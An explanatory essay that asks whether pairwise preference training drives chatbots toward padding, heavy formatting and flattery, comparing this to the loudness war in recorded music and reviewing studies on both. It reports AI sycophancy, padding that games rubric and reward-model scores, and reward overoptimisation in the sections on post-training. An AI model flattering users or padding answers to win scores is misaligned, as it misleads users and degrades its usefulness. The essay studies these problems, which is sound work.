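# Does pairwise preference training drive language models into a loudness war?

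## How comparison votes train a model, and what the loudness-war charge claims

Chatbots such as ChatGPT start out as language models, programs that have learned to predict text from an enormous amount of it. Developers then train them to answer requests, a stage called post-training. In one part of this stage, called preference training, a judge picks the better of two answers to the same request (a pairwise comparison), and developers train the model to produce answers that judges, or a model of the judges, prefer. Critics charge that this rewards whatever appeals at a quick look, including length, formatting, warmth and flattery. They compare the result to the "loudness war" in recorded music, in which record makers supposedly spoiled the sound of their releases by making each one louder than its rivals.

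Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer is "Ten minutes from when the water boils." Another gives the same time but opens with "Great question!", adds a heading, puts the time in bold, repeats it in a bulleted list, and ends with an egg emoji. Someone comparing the two at a glance may well prefer the second, because it looks as if more work went into it. A person who asks a chatbot thirty such questions a day would probably prefer the first. Both preferences are guesses that would need to be measured.

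Real pairs are rarely so clean. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert compares two answers about the capital of France. One is just "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and has the Eiffel Tower. Lambert's imaginary judge picks the longer answer, but that answer also contains more facts, which some judges may want. The instructions to the human judges behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, tie verbosity to the request. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. Judges rate each answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

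### From votes to a trained model

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first train the language model to imitate answers written by people. Next they collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Finally they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT made it standard in March 2022.

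The votes come from paid workers or from ordinary users. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a typical set-up in which the judge reads the conversation, sees two candidate replies and marks a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some scales allow a tie. Developers generally discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the winner. A smaller contract with a data supplier might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks.

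The winning answer in such a pair doesn't have to be correct, only preferred to the other answer. In a conversation with several turns, the judge normally votes only on the last reply. A vote therefore records a preference at one moment and doesn't show whether the answer proved useful the next day or whether the same style became irritating after a month.

The reward model turns these votes into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

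P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score of an answer, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the decorated egg answer scores 1.4 and the plain one 1.0, the difference of 0.4 gives the decorated answer a 60% chance of winning. A difference of 2 would give it 88%, and equal scores would give it 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave these chances unchanged. Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores so that the predicted chances match the recorded votes as closely as possible.

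Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, proved that if judges choose in the way the formula assumes, the ideal reward model recovers their underlying preferences exactly, up to a constant. So if judges favour bold type, a good reward model will score it higher. Dumoulin and colleagues also found that wrong assumptions about the judges can produce badly tuned models, and suggested that judges with diverse viewpoints would cause this problem. Lambert makes a related complaint that helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length all end up in one number, which developers then optimise hard against.

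That optimisation has a brake built in. The chatbot's training target is

expected reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is the chatbot as it was before preference training. The divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for its own answers have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. If β is large, the chatbot barely changes, but if β is small, training can change it a lot to raise its score, and a slight preference among judges can become a strong habit in the model. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 essay, gave one reason the penalty does not fully prevent this: a large model can change a great deal and still stay close to the reference on the text where developers measure the distance.

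Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. To score an answer, it divides the chatbot's probability for that answer by the reference model's, takes the log, and multiplies by β. It then puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the chatbot directly on the recorded votes.

Collecting new votes is a second safeguard, at least in principle. Dumoulin and colleagues note that developers usually repeat the training process several times, gathering new votes on the improved model's answers. If the answers have become too long, new judges can vote against them. But human votes are expensive, and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI judges or a ready-made reward model instead. A fixed reward model doesn't adjust when people start to find the answers too long.

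### Other kinds of feedback, and the position in 2026

Much feedback is not pairwise. A thumbs up or down, or a rating from 1 to 5, applies to a single answer. Automatic checks, such as running a program against its tests, don't depend on anyone's taste. Developers can also score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular request. These categories can overlap. For example, developers can pair a correct mathematical solution with an incorrect one and train on the pair, which makes the format pairwise without involving a judge's taste in presentation.

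Pairwise preference training is no longer the main part of post-training. Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that open recipes had added reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks by 2024, and that DeepSeek's R1 made it central in 2025. Many 2026 recipes train separate specialist models in areas like mathematics and coding, then merge them. In the accompanying podcast, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert says that reward models still exist but are no longer the key target. Timbers adds that the leading recipes have mostly dropped DPO and now include preferences in the reward for reinforcement learning.

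How much is left varies by developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). On tasks that no program can check, the model itself grades answers using rubrics, which requires only a small amount of human annotation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) still uses a judge model trained on human preferences, both throughout its main reinforcement-learning stage, which covers 21 training environments from mathematics to chat, and in a separate RLHF stage near the end. The judge's training data include HelpSteer3 and votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where the public chooses between the answers of two anonymous models. Timbers says on the podcast that the RLHF stage brought "pretty massive gains", and suspects that its decline elsewhere is partly due to fashion. In the sister model *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge model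 takes the human's place in a side-by-side comparison. It reads two candidate answers, reasons about the strengths of each, then scores and ranks them.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, suggests where preferences are still useful. Its last stage is RLHF against a ready-made reward model, with a length penalty. The developers found requests with complicated constraints unsuitable for this stage, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met them, and they settled on prompts from an older RLHF dataset. Judging by what developers have published, pairwise preferences seem to be a smaller part of training in 2026 than they were, often come late, and matter most for a model's conversational style. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

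Replacing pairwise rewards does not necessarily remove padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examined a model trained on rubric scores. A judge model compared answers from before and after the training and preferred the new ones in 262 of 300 pairs. Yet at most 1% of the new answers it preferred met a criterion against redundancy, while the earlier model met it 35–42% of the time. Training on the rubric produced the padding, and the judge preferred the padded answers anyway. If the loudness-war charge holds, it may apply to any training that rewards visible effort, including pairwise voting.

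### The charge as four conditions

Sean Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, puts a popular version of the complaint. Goedecke once thought that anonymous public voting was the best possible way to find the strongest model, and came to think that the top of the table had filled up with "slop". That is a complaint about taste. A loudness war is something more specific, and it needs four things to hold at once:

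1. Immediate advantage: a feature wins side-by-side comparisons when the content is equal.
2. Escalation: training or rivalry pushes the feature beyond what the judges wanted.
3. Delayed cost: the feature makes the product worse for people who go on using it.
4. A competitive trap: no producer can stop alone without losing.

If any of these is missing, the problem is different and usually milder. If a chatbot overshoots but competition doesn't stop its maker from correcting it, the maker can fix the defect. If heavy formatting does no harm later, then people simply like it, and the critics who dislike it are in the minority.

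The cleanest evidence on immediate advantage comes from changing only an answer's presentation and letting judges choose between the two versions. A win rate clearly above 50% for the changed version supports the charge, and one at or below 50% counts against it. The tendency of longer answers to win in ordinary voting is much weaker evidence, because longer answers often contain more information. It also matters who is judging, since a reward model's bias bears on what training rewards but only human judgments are evidence about people. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all show strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emoji.

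The telling sign of escalation is a reward score that keeps rising while independent judges start to prefer earlier versions of the model. Longer answers alone are not enough evidence, since the judges may have wanted longer answers than the original model gave. If a feature such as length grows and then levels off where judges like it, the training has worked. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) contains a case of overshoot. A small chatbot trained against a specially trained judge model rose to 803 on an independent rating scale, then fell to 501 by step 460. A chatbot trained against an off-the-shelf judge stood at 542 at that step. When the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, the trained judge kept its advantage throughout. These ratings measure overall quality, however, so we cannot tell from them whether length, formatting or something else caused the decline.

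Testing for delayed harm requires following people over time. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign users to a plainer or a showier chatbot and, weeks later, compare whether they finished their work, what they remembered, and whether they still wanted to use the chatbot. Equal results would count against the charge, and so would a lasting preference for the showier chatbot. Shorter studies can still reveal harms that a vote misses. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, discusses a study of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. After one exchange with a flattering chatbot, people in the study were less willing to admit their part in what they had done, although users prefer such chatbots. That harm is real, but one interaction cannot show how a chatbot affects people over months.

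The competitive trap is a claim about companies, so laboratory comparisons provide little evidence about it. Better evidence would be a company that toned its model down and lost rank, users or revenue to rivals that did not. According to the study that Schneier quotes, there has been "little incentive for sycophancy to diminish", because users like it and it drives engagement. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it is not an observed case of a company losing out through restraint. On the other side, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) shows that rewarding shorter answers during RLHF can cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy. The shorter answers may still have lost the model some votes, but companies can attract customers in other ways. Goedecke points out that the public's idea of the strongest models had differed from the leaderboard for at least a year, with Anthropic's Claude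 Sonnet models as an example. A company with that kind of reputation can lose some side-by-side votes and still attract customers.

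## The loudness war in recorded music

Loudness in recorded music is easier to study than chatbot style because a meter can measure it, and researchers can still measure records from the 1970s. The industry has also tried a fix, which has had more than a decade to take effect.

### How a record gets louder

A digital recording stores sound as a series of numbers with a maximum value, called 0 dBFS (zero decibels relative to full scale). Lower levels are negative, so a peak at −6 dBFS reaches about half the maximum. Once a song's highest peak reaches the maximum, turning the whole song up further cuts the tops off the peaks, which is called clipping and can cause audible distortion.

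The ear judges loudness mostly by the average level, not the peaks. An engineer can therefore make a recording sound louder by flattening the peaks, which leaves room to raise everything else. A compressor automatically turns down the loudest moments, and a limiter is a stricter compressor that lets nothing past a chosen level. Both perform dynamic range compression, which narrows the gap between loud and quiet sounds and is unrelated to the file compression that makes an MP3 small. Critics call it hypercompression when they think it is heavy enough to harm the music.

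Emmanuel Deruty gives an example in *'Dynamic Range' & The Loudness War* (Sound on Sound, 2011), using a song whose peaks already reach the maximum level. A limiter set to act 6 dB below the maximum raises the quiet passages by 6 dB and the loud ones by 5 dB. Setting it to act 12 dB below the maximum raises the quiet passages by another 6 dB, but the loud ones by only 3 dB more. The whole song is then 8 to 12 dB higher in level, and the gap between its loud and quiet parts has shrunk by 4 dB.

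Reissues show the same thing on real records. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* (Heydari, 2026) measured three releases of Nirvana's acoustic song "Something in the Way". Between a 1991 edition and the 2021 remaster, the average level rose by 7.2 dB, but the highest peak rose by only 0.65 dB. Nearly all the extra loudness came from reducing the gap between peak and average, called the crest factor, from 17.8 dB to 11.3 dB. The 1991 edition was made for audiophiles, so the ordinary CD of the time may have been louder.

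When someone compares two versions of one recording, the louder version tends to sound better. The ear is less sensitive to low and very high notes than to those in the middle, especially at low volume, so turning the music up brings out the bass and treble more than the rest and makes the recording seem fuller and clearer. Listeners may not notice that the volume has changed. Bob Katz, an American mastering engineer (mastering is the final adjustment of a recording before release), describes a comparison in which a 0.2 dB error in matching the levels, about 2% in the height of the sound wave, came across as greater depth. One anecdote is weak evidence, but this risk is why careful experimenters match the loudness of two recordings before asking which one people prefer.

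A listener at home can get the same fullness by turning up the volume. A loud master (the finished version released to the public) has an advantage only when people hear it next to a quieter one at the same volume setting.

### From jukeboxes to *Death Magnetic*

In the usual account of how the loudness war began, people in the 1950s noticed that jukebox customers tended to play the louder records more often. Robjohns gives this account in a 2014 article for Sound on Sound but does not present it as established fact. The explanation makes sense, because jukebox owners often set one volume for every disc. Producers also wanted loud singles to impress the programme directors who chose songs for radio. Motown's singles had a reputation as some of the loudest in the business.

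Vinyl limited how loud a record could be. Bob Ludwig's loud master of *Led Zeppelin II* (1969) made the needle mistrack on some record players, so the label recalled the album and issued a quieter version. The compact disc, introduced in the 1980s, plays equally well however high the recorded level. According to Robjohns, early digital converters also sounded best when the peaks came close to the maximum, so engineers gave up the safety margin they had kept above the normal level on tape and vinyl.

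For most of the 1980s, the average level of a typical rock song was about −16.8 dBFS. In 1994, the company Waves released the L1, the first mass-produced digital limiter with look-ahead, which detects peaks slightly in advance and turns the signal down before they arrive. A year later, many tracks on Oasis's *(What's the Story) Morning Glory?* averaged −8 dBFS. That is almost 9 dB higher, and a common rule of thumb is that a 10 dB increase sounds about twice as loud. Few records of 1995 went that far, but by the early 2000s loud mastering was widespread, and labels were also using it on reissues of older music.

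Larger samples also show music getting louder. Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, found that loudness had grown over time. Their sample held 464,411 songs from 1955 to 2010, according to the review *On computational approaches to Pop music culture* (2026). Deruty measured 4,500 tracks from successful or acclaimed albums released between 1969 and 2010, leaving out obvious remasters. The average level climbed steadily from 1982 to 2005 and ended roughly 5 dB above that of the 1970s. The typical increase was therefore smaller than the jump to Oasis suggests.

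Metallica's *Death Magnetic* (2008) brought the complaint into the general press. Its average level was so high that the peaks clipped, and buyers complained about the distortion. Ted Jensen, a mastering engineer on the album, criticised the approach. The video game *Guitar Hero III* offered a less compressed version of the same songs, and people who had already bought the CD went looking for it. Some paying customers clearly preferred less compression when the performances were the same, but they were a self-selected group and may have read about the problem before they heard it.

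### Flatter peaks, but not flatter songs

Deruty found that engineers flattened the peaks in recorded music. In the 4,500 tracks, the crest factor fell by about 3 dB from the early 1980s, and the share of the signal close to the maximum rose steeply after 1990. But Deruty found no clear fall in how much the loudness varied over the course of a song. This result does not support the usual criticism that the loudness war removed music's dynamics, the contrast between loud and quiet.

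The main measure here was loudness range, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) defined in 2010. Every second, a meter measures the loudness of a three-second stretch of the song. It discards near-silence and anything more than 20 dB below the average, then drops the quietest 10% and the loudest 5% of the remaining values. The loudness range is the difference between the quietest and loudest values left. It fell gradually from 1969 to 1980, held steady until 1991, and showed no clear decline in the years when limiting became heavy. Three seconds is too long to register a drum hit, so Deruty repeated the analysis with windows from 0.05 to 12.8 seconds and again found no clear effect. Damien Tardieu of IRCAM, a music research institute in Paris, got a similar result for loudness range from 20,000 songs in the EMI catalogue.

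Deruty argues that limiting could increase so much without reducing the variation because the music itself had changed. Rap brought sparse arrangements with very loud drums, and many newer songs set a nearly empty verse against a dense chorus. Lady Gaga's "Telephone" (2010) has larger swings in level than the Beatles' "Come Together" (1969), and those swings follow the song's structure. Deruty compares the result to a magazine in which every photograph has become brighter while keeping its contrast.

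More recent hits fit this account. *Mastering trends in 2024* (Stewart, 2024) measured 54 songs that reached the global top ten that year and found no meaningful link between overall loudness and loudness range. The third-loudest song had the third-widest range.

The 4,500 tracks rule out the broad claim that modern pop as a whole varies less in loudness than older pop, but Deruty goes too far in claiming to have settled the matter "beyond any doubt". The explanation of why variation held up is plausible, but testing it would require the unmastered recordings. A steady average across different artists and styles also cannot show what limiting did to any one record. The Nirvana comparison is better evidence of that, since the performance is the same and the crest factor is 6.5 dB lower.

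*Death Magnetic* is an exception even by Deruty's measurements. Its crest factors are as low as those on Kanye West's *My Beautiful Dark Twisted Fantasy*, but West's album keeps far more contrast between passages. Metallica's steady, distorted guitars already varied little in loudness, so the compressed album sounds dense throughout. On this view, whether a given amount of limiting ruins a record depends on the music.

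Earl Vickers, an audio engineer at the chip maker STMicroelectronics, raised hearing damage as another possible harm. In *The Loudness War* (2010), Vickers assumed that this damage depends on the total sound energy reaching the ear, so that compressed music, which spends more time at high levels, would do more harm. On a web page accompanying the paper, Vickers later reported having second thoughts after the researcher Susan Rogers pointed to work suggesting that short bursts of sound are much more dangerous than continuous noise. If that is right, flattening the drum hits might even protect listeners. Vickers regards the question as open. Listening tests are needed to answer the separate question of whether people dislike heavy compression or tire of it.

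### A trap or a mistake?

Vickers also uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to examine whether record labels were caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other side does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Vickers argues that this describes the loudness war only if loudness increases sales, and that otherwise the labels are simply making a mistake.

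Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose that two labels each start with 3 points, and that heavy compression costs a label 1 point because its record sounds worse. If loudness sells, a loud record also takes 2 points from a quieter rival. One label's results are then as follows:

| The label's choice | Loudness sells, rival stays dynamic | Loudness sells, rival goes loud | Loudness doesn't sell, whatever the rival does |
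|---|---|---|---|
| Stay dynamic | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Go loud | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If loudness sells, a label scores more by going loud, whether the other label stays quiet (4 points against 3) or goes loud (2 against 1). Both labels therefore go loud and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by staying quiet. If loudness doesn't sell, a label that goes loud just loses a point.

The two situations need different solutions. Labels in a true dilemma may already know that they are harming the music, but whoever stops first loses sales, so lecturing them achieves nothing and someone has to change the rules for everyone. Labels that are mistaken could stop at any time, and good evidence might persuade them. In the shorter journal version (2011), Vickers leans towards the second reading and identifies the underlying cause as "the belief that louder recordings sell better".

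Vickers tested that belief on 173 charting albums and found no significant correlation between loudness and sales ranking. In a sample that size, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a weak effect. Fame, marketing and the songs themselves also probably affect sales far more than mastering does. Because every album in the sample had charted, the test could not show whether quiet records were more likely to miss the charts.

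Dave Viney, a postgraduate student at the London College of Music, measured the loudness of 30 singles, analysed sales records, ran listening panels and polled 36 producers and engineers (Sound on Sound, 2009). Viney too found no significant correlation between loudness and commercial success. But with 30 singles, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the study could have missed even a moderate effect. Viney also concluded that "the obsession with compression tends to limit commercial success", which doesn't follow from finding no correlation.

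There is some evidence on the other side. TNT-Audio, a hi-fi magazine, quotes a study in which hits were louder than the songs at the bottom of the charts. This doesn't necessarily mean that loudness made them hits, because successful artists may just have worked with engineers who mastered loud.

A few famous acts held back on compression. In 2008 Ludwig offered three masters of Guns N' Roses' *Chinese Democracy*, and the co-producers, including Axl Rose, picked the least compressed. The mixing engineer of Daft Punk's *Random Access Memories* deliberately compressed it less than usual, and it became one of the biggest albums of 2013 and won a Grammy award for its engineering. The lighter compression did not obviously hurt Daft Punk, although an unknown band might have had less freedom to choose it.

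This evidence fits a mistake better than a dilemma. Still, a label with a lot of money at stake might care about an advantage too small for 173 albums to reveal. Mastering engineers may also have faced a dilemma of their own. In 2006 Angelo Montrone, an executive at a Sony-owned company, wrote in an open letter that engineers were making releases louder, either under pressure or before anyone asked, to get the attention of industry leaders. If executives choose the louder of two masters, an engineer who delivers a quiet one can lose the job even when record buyers don't care. Much like the programme directors of the 1950s, those executives heard many recordings in a row and chose between them quickly.

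### Measuring loudness and turning it down

The solution came largely from television. Broadcasters had replaced the staff who balanced sound by ear with automatic systems that checked only the peaks, and advertisers took advantage by compressing their commercials heavily. Robjohns reports that the loudest adverts could be 4 to 8 dB louder than the programmes around them, while viewers tolerate a rise of only about 2.4 dB above their preferred level. After years of complaints, the International Telecommunication Union published a standard for measuring loudness, BS.1770, in 2006.

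The method is fairly simple. A filter first reduces the deep bass and boosts the treble a little, as a rough imitation of the ear. The meter then computes the average power of the filtered signal in short overlapping blocks and combines the channels:

loudness = −0.691 + 10 × log₁₀(Σ G × z)

Here z is the average power in one channel, and G is a weight, equal to 1 for the left and right channels of a stereo recording. The result is in LUFS, the standard unit of measured loudness relative to the digital maximum. Values nearer zero mean louder sound, and one unit equals one decibel. Since a revision in 2011, the meter has ignored blocks below −70 LUFS, and then any more than 10 units below the average of the rest. Without this rule, a film with long silences would measure as quieter than it sounds. The average of the remaining blocks is the integrated loudness, a single number for the whole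 recording.

Once a recording has such a number, a player can use it to adjust the volume. The Audio Engineering Society (AES) describes the procedure in *Loudness Normalization*: measure the full length of the recording, then apply one fixed volume change that brings it to the target. For a recording at −27 LUFS and a target of −24 LUFS, the player raises the volume by 3 dB. This preserves the contrasts in loudness within the recording, unlike the compression that radio stations apply to everything they play.

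Music players had a form of loudness normalization before broadcasters did. ReplayGain, introduced in 2001, stores a suggested volume change with the audio, and a player can apply or ignore it. The EBU's recommendation R 128 set a target of −23 LUFS for European television in 2010. Streaming services chose louder targets. *Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (2024) gives −14 LUFS for Spotify and −16 for Apple Music. *Analyzing Loudness Aspects of 4.2 Million Musical Albums* (Grimm, 2019) recommended −14 for mobile listening and −18 or lower for home equipment, based on the streaming service Tidal's catalogue and a small listening study. Tidal adopted the recommendation.

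Grimm also recommended treating each album as a unit. If a service sets every track to the same loudness, a quiet ballad plays as loudly as the rock song before it. AES therefore advises services to set an album's volume by its loudest track and adjust the other tracks by the same amount.

Now take two masters of one song. Both have peaks at 0 dBFS, but one measures −8 LUFS and the other −14. A service with a target of −14 LUFS plays them like this:

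| Master | Loudness without normalisation | Volume change | Loudness with normalisation | Highest peak with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | −8 LUFS | −6 dB | −14 LUFS | −6 dBFS |
| Dynamic | −14 LUFS | none | −14 LUFS | 0 dBFS |

Without normalisation, the loud master plays 6 dB louder than the dynamic one. Normalisation makes the two equally loud, but the drum hits on the dynamic master can still rise twice as high. Flattening the peaks therefore gains the engineer no loudness. Robjohns also argues that heavily compressed music sounds dull and feeble once its extra volume has gone.

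Some services, including YouTube and Tidal, turn down tracks that are louder than their target but don't turn up quieter ones. A master at −20 LUFS therefore plays 6 dB below tracks at the −14 LUFS target. Labels still have a reason to reach the target but should have none to exceed it.

### After normalisation

In an October 2013 press release, *The Last Battle of the Loudness War Has Been Won*, Katz predicted that the war would be over by mid-2014. He had spent several hours measuring Apple's new iTunes Radio, where normalisation was always on, and found that songs averaged −16.5 LUFS and usually stayed within 1.5 dB of that. He reasoned that if everything on such a popular service played equally loud, nobody would have a reason to go on making loud masters. Robjohns thought that Katz might well be right, but expected production habits to change gradually.

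In November 2015, Katz (2015) was still asking in *Sound Board* whether anyone could stop the loudness war in streaming. By April 2023, YouTube and most music streaming services had adopted normalisation (Houghton, 2023, in *Ian Shepherd On Loudness & Dynamics*), but masters remained loud. Ian Shepherd, a British mastering engineer who had published a post called "How Spotify will end the Loudness Wars" in 2009, admitted around March 2024 that he had been "more than a little over-optimistic". Mainstream releases routinely reached −8 LUFS or louder, and the latest Beatles single measured −6 LUFS.

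Stewart's measurements from the same year agree with this. The 54 top-ten songs averaged −8.3 LUFS, and most fell within one unit of that. The quietest, by Taylor Swift, measured −11.1, so every song in the sample was louder than Spotify's target of −14. Stewart was writing for iZotope, which sells mastering software, but the songs are named, so anyone can easily check the measurements. *Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters*, however, found that finished masters clustered around −14 LUFS, which suggests that some engineers aim for the streaming target, though about 79% of the masters were louder than −14.

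There is less data for 2025 and 2026. Mastering The Mix's *Mastering Trends for 2026*, also from a software vendor, covers the 15 most-streamed songs on Spotify in 2025, which reached −6 to −7 LUFS at their loudest moments. In Stewart's sample, the loudest moments were generally 2 to 4 units above the song's overall loudness, so these songs probably measured between −8 and −11 overall, with no sign of a drop to −14.

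*The loudness war was real. It stopped in 2013* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) provides the longest recent series from outside the recording industry. It is an automated analysis of 11,337 albums from a public database to which volunteers submit dynamic range scores, where a low score means heavy compression. The average score fell from 12.6 in the 1980s to 9.1 in the 2000s, then stayed almost level, at 9.2 in the 2010s and 9.3 so far in the 2020s. The fitted trend turns in 2013, around when normalised playback began to spread.

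That would mean normalisation, or something else at the time, stopped the escalation without reversing it. But the lowest score in the analysis is 7, while Vickers found albums scoring as low as 3 in the same database. If the most compressed albums are missing, the decline could seem to stop at 2013 only because the sample excludes lower scores. Volunteers also tend to submit the kinds of music that collectors care about, so the series is a poor guide to current pop.

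Taste is one explanation for why engineers kept making loud masters that most players turn down. Listeners and musicians have had thirty years to get used to dense, limited sound, and in some genres it has become part of the style. Shepherd accepts that many people believe this but doubts that loudness itself creates the sound they want, since arrangement, tonal balance and distortion matter more. If taste is the whole explanation, people use compression because they like it, and normalisation has little to fix.

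Habit may also keep masters loud. When Shepherd asked in a Facebook group for audio professionals, more than 75% of artists, engineers and producers said they switched normalisation off to hear the music "as it really is", compared with 17% of ordinary users. A poll in one group is weak evidence about a profession, but it suggests that the people who approve masters often compare them without normalisation, which gives the louder one an advantage. Labels and artists who are convinced that loud masters sell also put engineers under intense pressure.

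Engineers may also worry about the places where normalisation doesn't apply. Shepherd considers this the most likely reason and estimates that about one listener in five hears music without it, such as on CD, on Bandcamp or in a web browser. Heydari similarly wrote in 2026 that players and apps often bypass normalisation or handle it inconsistently, which gives engineers an incentive to build the loudness into the file. Heydari proposes a file format that can store peaks above 0 dBFS. An engineer could then raise the level without flattening the peaks, and a listener could recover them in full by turning the signal down before it leaves the digital player. This would help only if engineers left the peaks in, and those who like the sound of limiting have no reason to do so.

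The made-up scores from earlier show why a small remaining audience can matter. If only a fifth of listeners hear the difference in volume, the 2 points that a loud record takes from its rival shrink to 0.4. That is less than the 1 point a record loses through compression, so a label that believes compression does this harm should now stay dynamic. But a label that thinks compression does no harm, or that its audience enjoys it, still gains 0.4 points by going loud. Normalisation reduced the reward for loudness but did not change anyone's opinion of how loud records sound.

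## Listening tests with the volume matched

Music is still mastered loud even though most streaming services turn loud tracks down. One possible reason is that people like the sound of compression itself. Only a test with the loudness matched can check this, because otherwise listeners may choose the compressed version just because it is louder.

Matching the volume also makes a test more like listening at home, where people can adjust the volume themselves. *Loudness Normalisation* (Ronan, Sazdov and Ward, 2014) reviews research on how much the level has to change before listeners adjust it. In one experiment, they were likely to turn the sound down after a rise of 2 or 3 dB, but turned it up only after a drop of 6 dB. A slightly louder master can therefore keep its advantage for a whole song, but listeners would probably turn down a much louder one.

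### Matching energy and matching loudness

Giving two versions the same average signal energy is a simple way to match their volume, but the ear doesn't respond to average energy alone. In earlier research, compressed speech sounded louder than uncompressed speech with the same energy. If music behaves the same way, matching only the energy still gives the compressed version a small volume advantage. The alternative is to use a mathematical model of hearing to estimate how loud each version sounds from moment to moment, and to match the averages of those estimates.

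*Perceived Quality of Recorded Music Processed through Compression Hearing Aids* (Croghan, 2013) describes an experiment that Croghan first published with Kathryn Arehart and James Kates in 2012. The experiment is the most useful of these tests because the same people judged the same music with and without volume matching. The 24 listeners had normal hearing, and 14 were musicians. They heard two excerpts of about 13 seconds each through headphones, one from a rock song and one from a university orchestra's recording of Mozart's overture to *The Magic Flute*. Both recordings came straight from the engineers, before mastering.

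Croghan put each excerpt through a limiter at five threshold settings, with lower thresholds giving heavier limiting, and kept an uncompressed version. Listeners heard every pair of versions in both orders and said which one they preferred and whether they preferred it slightly, moderately or much. They also compared the versions for loudness, pleasantness and how much the loudness varied. The tests took each listener about six hours over several visits.

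For the rock excerpt, the average results were as follows:

| Limiter threshold | Playback level when unmatched | Preference when unmatched | Preference when matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limiting | 54 dB | Lowest | High |
| −8 dBFS | 62 dB | Higher | About the same |
| −12 dBFS | 66 dB | Higher still | About the same |
| −16 dBFS | 68 dB | No clear further gain | Falling |
| −20 dBFS | 69 dB | No clear further gain | Falling |
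| −24 dBFS | 70 dB | No clear further gain | Falling |

The mildest setting raised the rock excerpt by 8 dB but barely changed its crest factor. Listeners preferred it to the uncompressed version when it was louder but had no preference when the volumes were matched. They seem to have liked the extra volume and cared little about the compression itself.

Heavy limiting, by contrast, lowered preference for both excerpts when the volume was matched. Without matching, it still lowered preference for the Mozart, but listeners liked the heavily limited rock about as much as the moderately limited version. The extra volume apparently made up for whatever the limiter had done to the sound.

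The heavy settings were close to commercial practice for rock. Croghan measured five commercial rock and pop recordings from 2006 to 2011, and their average level was −7.2 dBFS. The rock excerpt reached −9.2 dBFS at the −12 setting and −6.8 dBFS at the −16 setting, so ordinary releases were roughly at the level where the matched ratings began to fall. Four commercial classical recordings averaged −19.8 dBFS, close to the uncompressed Mozart. Five recordings are a small sample, and limiting affects some songs differently from others, but the result suggests that typical rock masters of the period were a little more compressed than listeners would have chosen at equal volume.

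The matching seems to have left the most heavily limited versions too quiet, though. After equalising the energy, Croghan ran the versions through the hearing model, which estimated that the three most heavily limited ones would still sound too loud. Croghan therefore turned those three down until their average energy was roughly 1 to 1.6 dB below that of the uncompressed version. Listeners then rated them as quieter than the others, so part of the dislike of heavy limiting could come from the preference for louder sound.

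Croghan suggests that the versions may instead have been so nearly equal in loudness that people answered the loudness question on some other basis. We can't tell from the ratings, because they followed the average energy, the estimated maximum loudness and the crest factor almost equally closely. The differences in rated loudness were also much smaller than in the unmatched test. But mastering engineers worry about errors of a fraction of a decibel, and an error of 1 dB is not negligible here.

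Listeners also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the unmatched test, nine of the 24 listeners liked the rock excerpt more with every increase in compression, and only one liked it less each time. For the Mozart, three liked it more each time and five liked it less. Most listeners preferred a level of compression somewhere in the middle. Neither musical training nor age predicted a listener's preference.

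When the compressed rock was louder, people without musical training also reported that it had larger changes in loudness, although limiting had made the changes smaller. Musicians made the same mistake at the milder settings but began to notice the reduction at the heavier ones. The overall volume probably obscured the changes that listeners were supposed to judge.

### Remasters, genres and single instruments

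In *Perceptual Effects of Dynamic Range Compression in Popular Music Recordings*, Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen (2014) took 15-second clips from commercial recordings of fifteen popular songs, using both the original release and a more compressed remaster of each. They chose songs whose remasters had a reputation for sounding worse. After matching the loudness, they asked 22 university music students which version they preferred.

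The students chose the original 54.4% of the time, which is too close to an even split to count as a preference (p = 0.12). They didn't hear any difference in "depth" either. Each pair came up twice, and students could replay it as often as they liked, but in 46% of cases they gave a different answer the second time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

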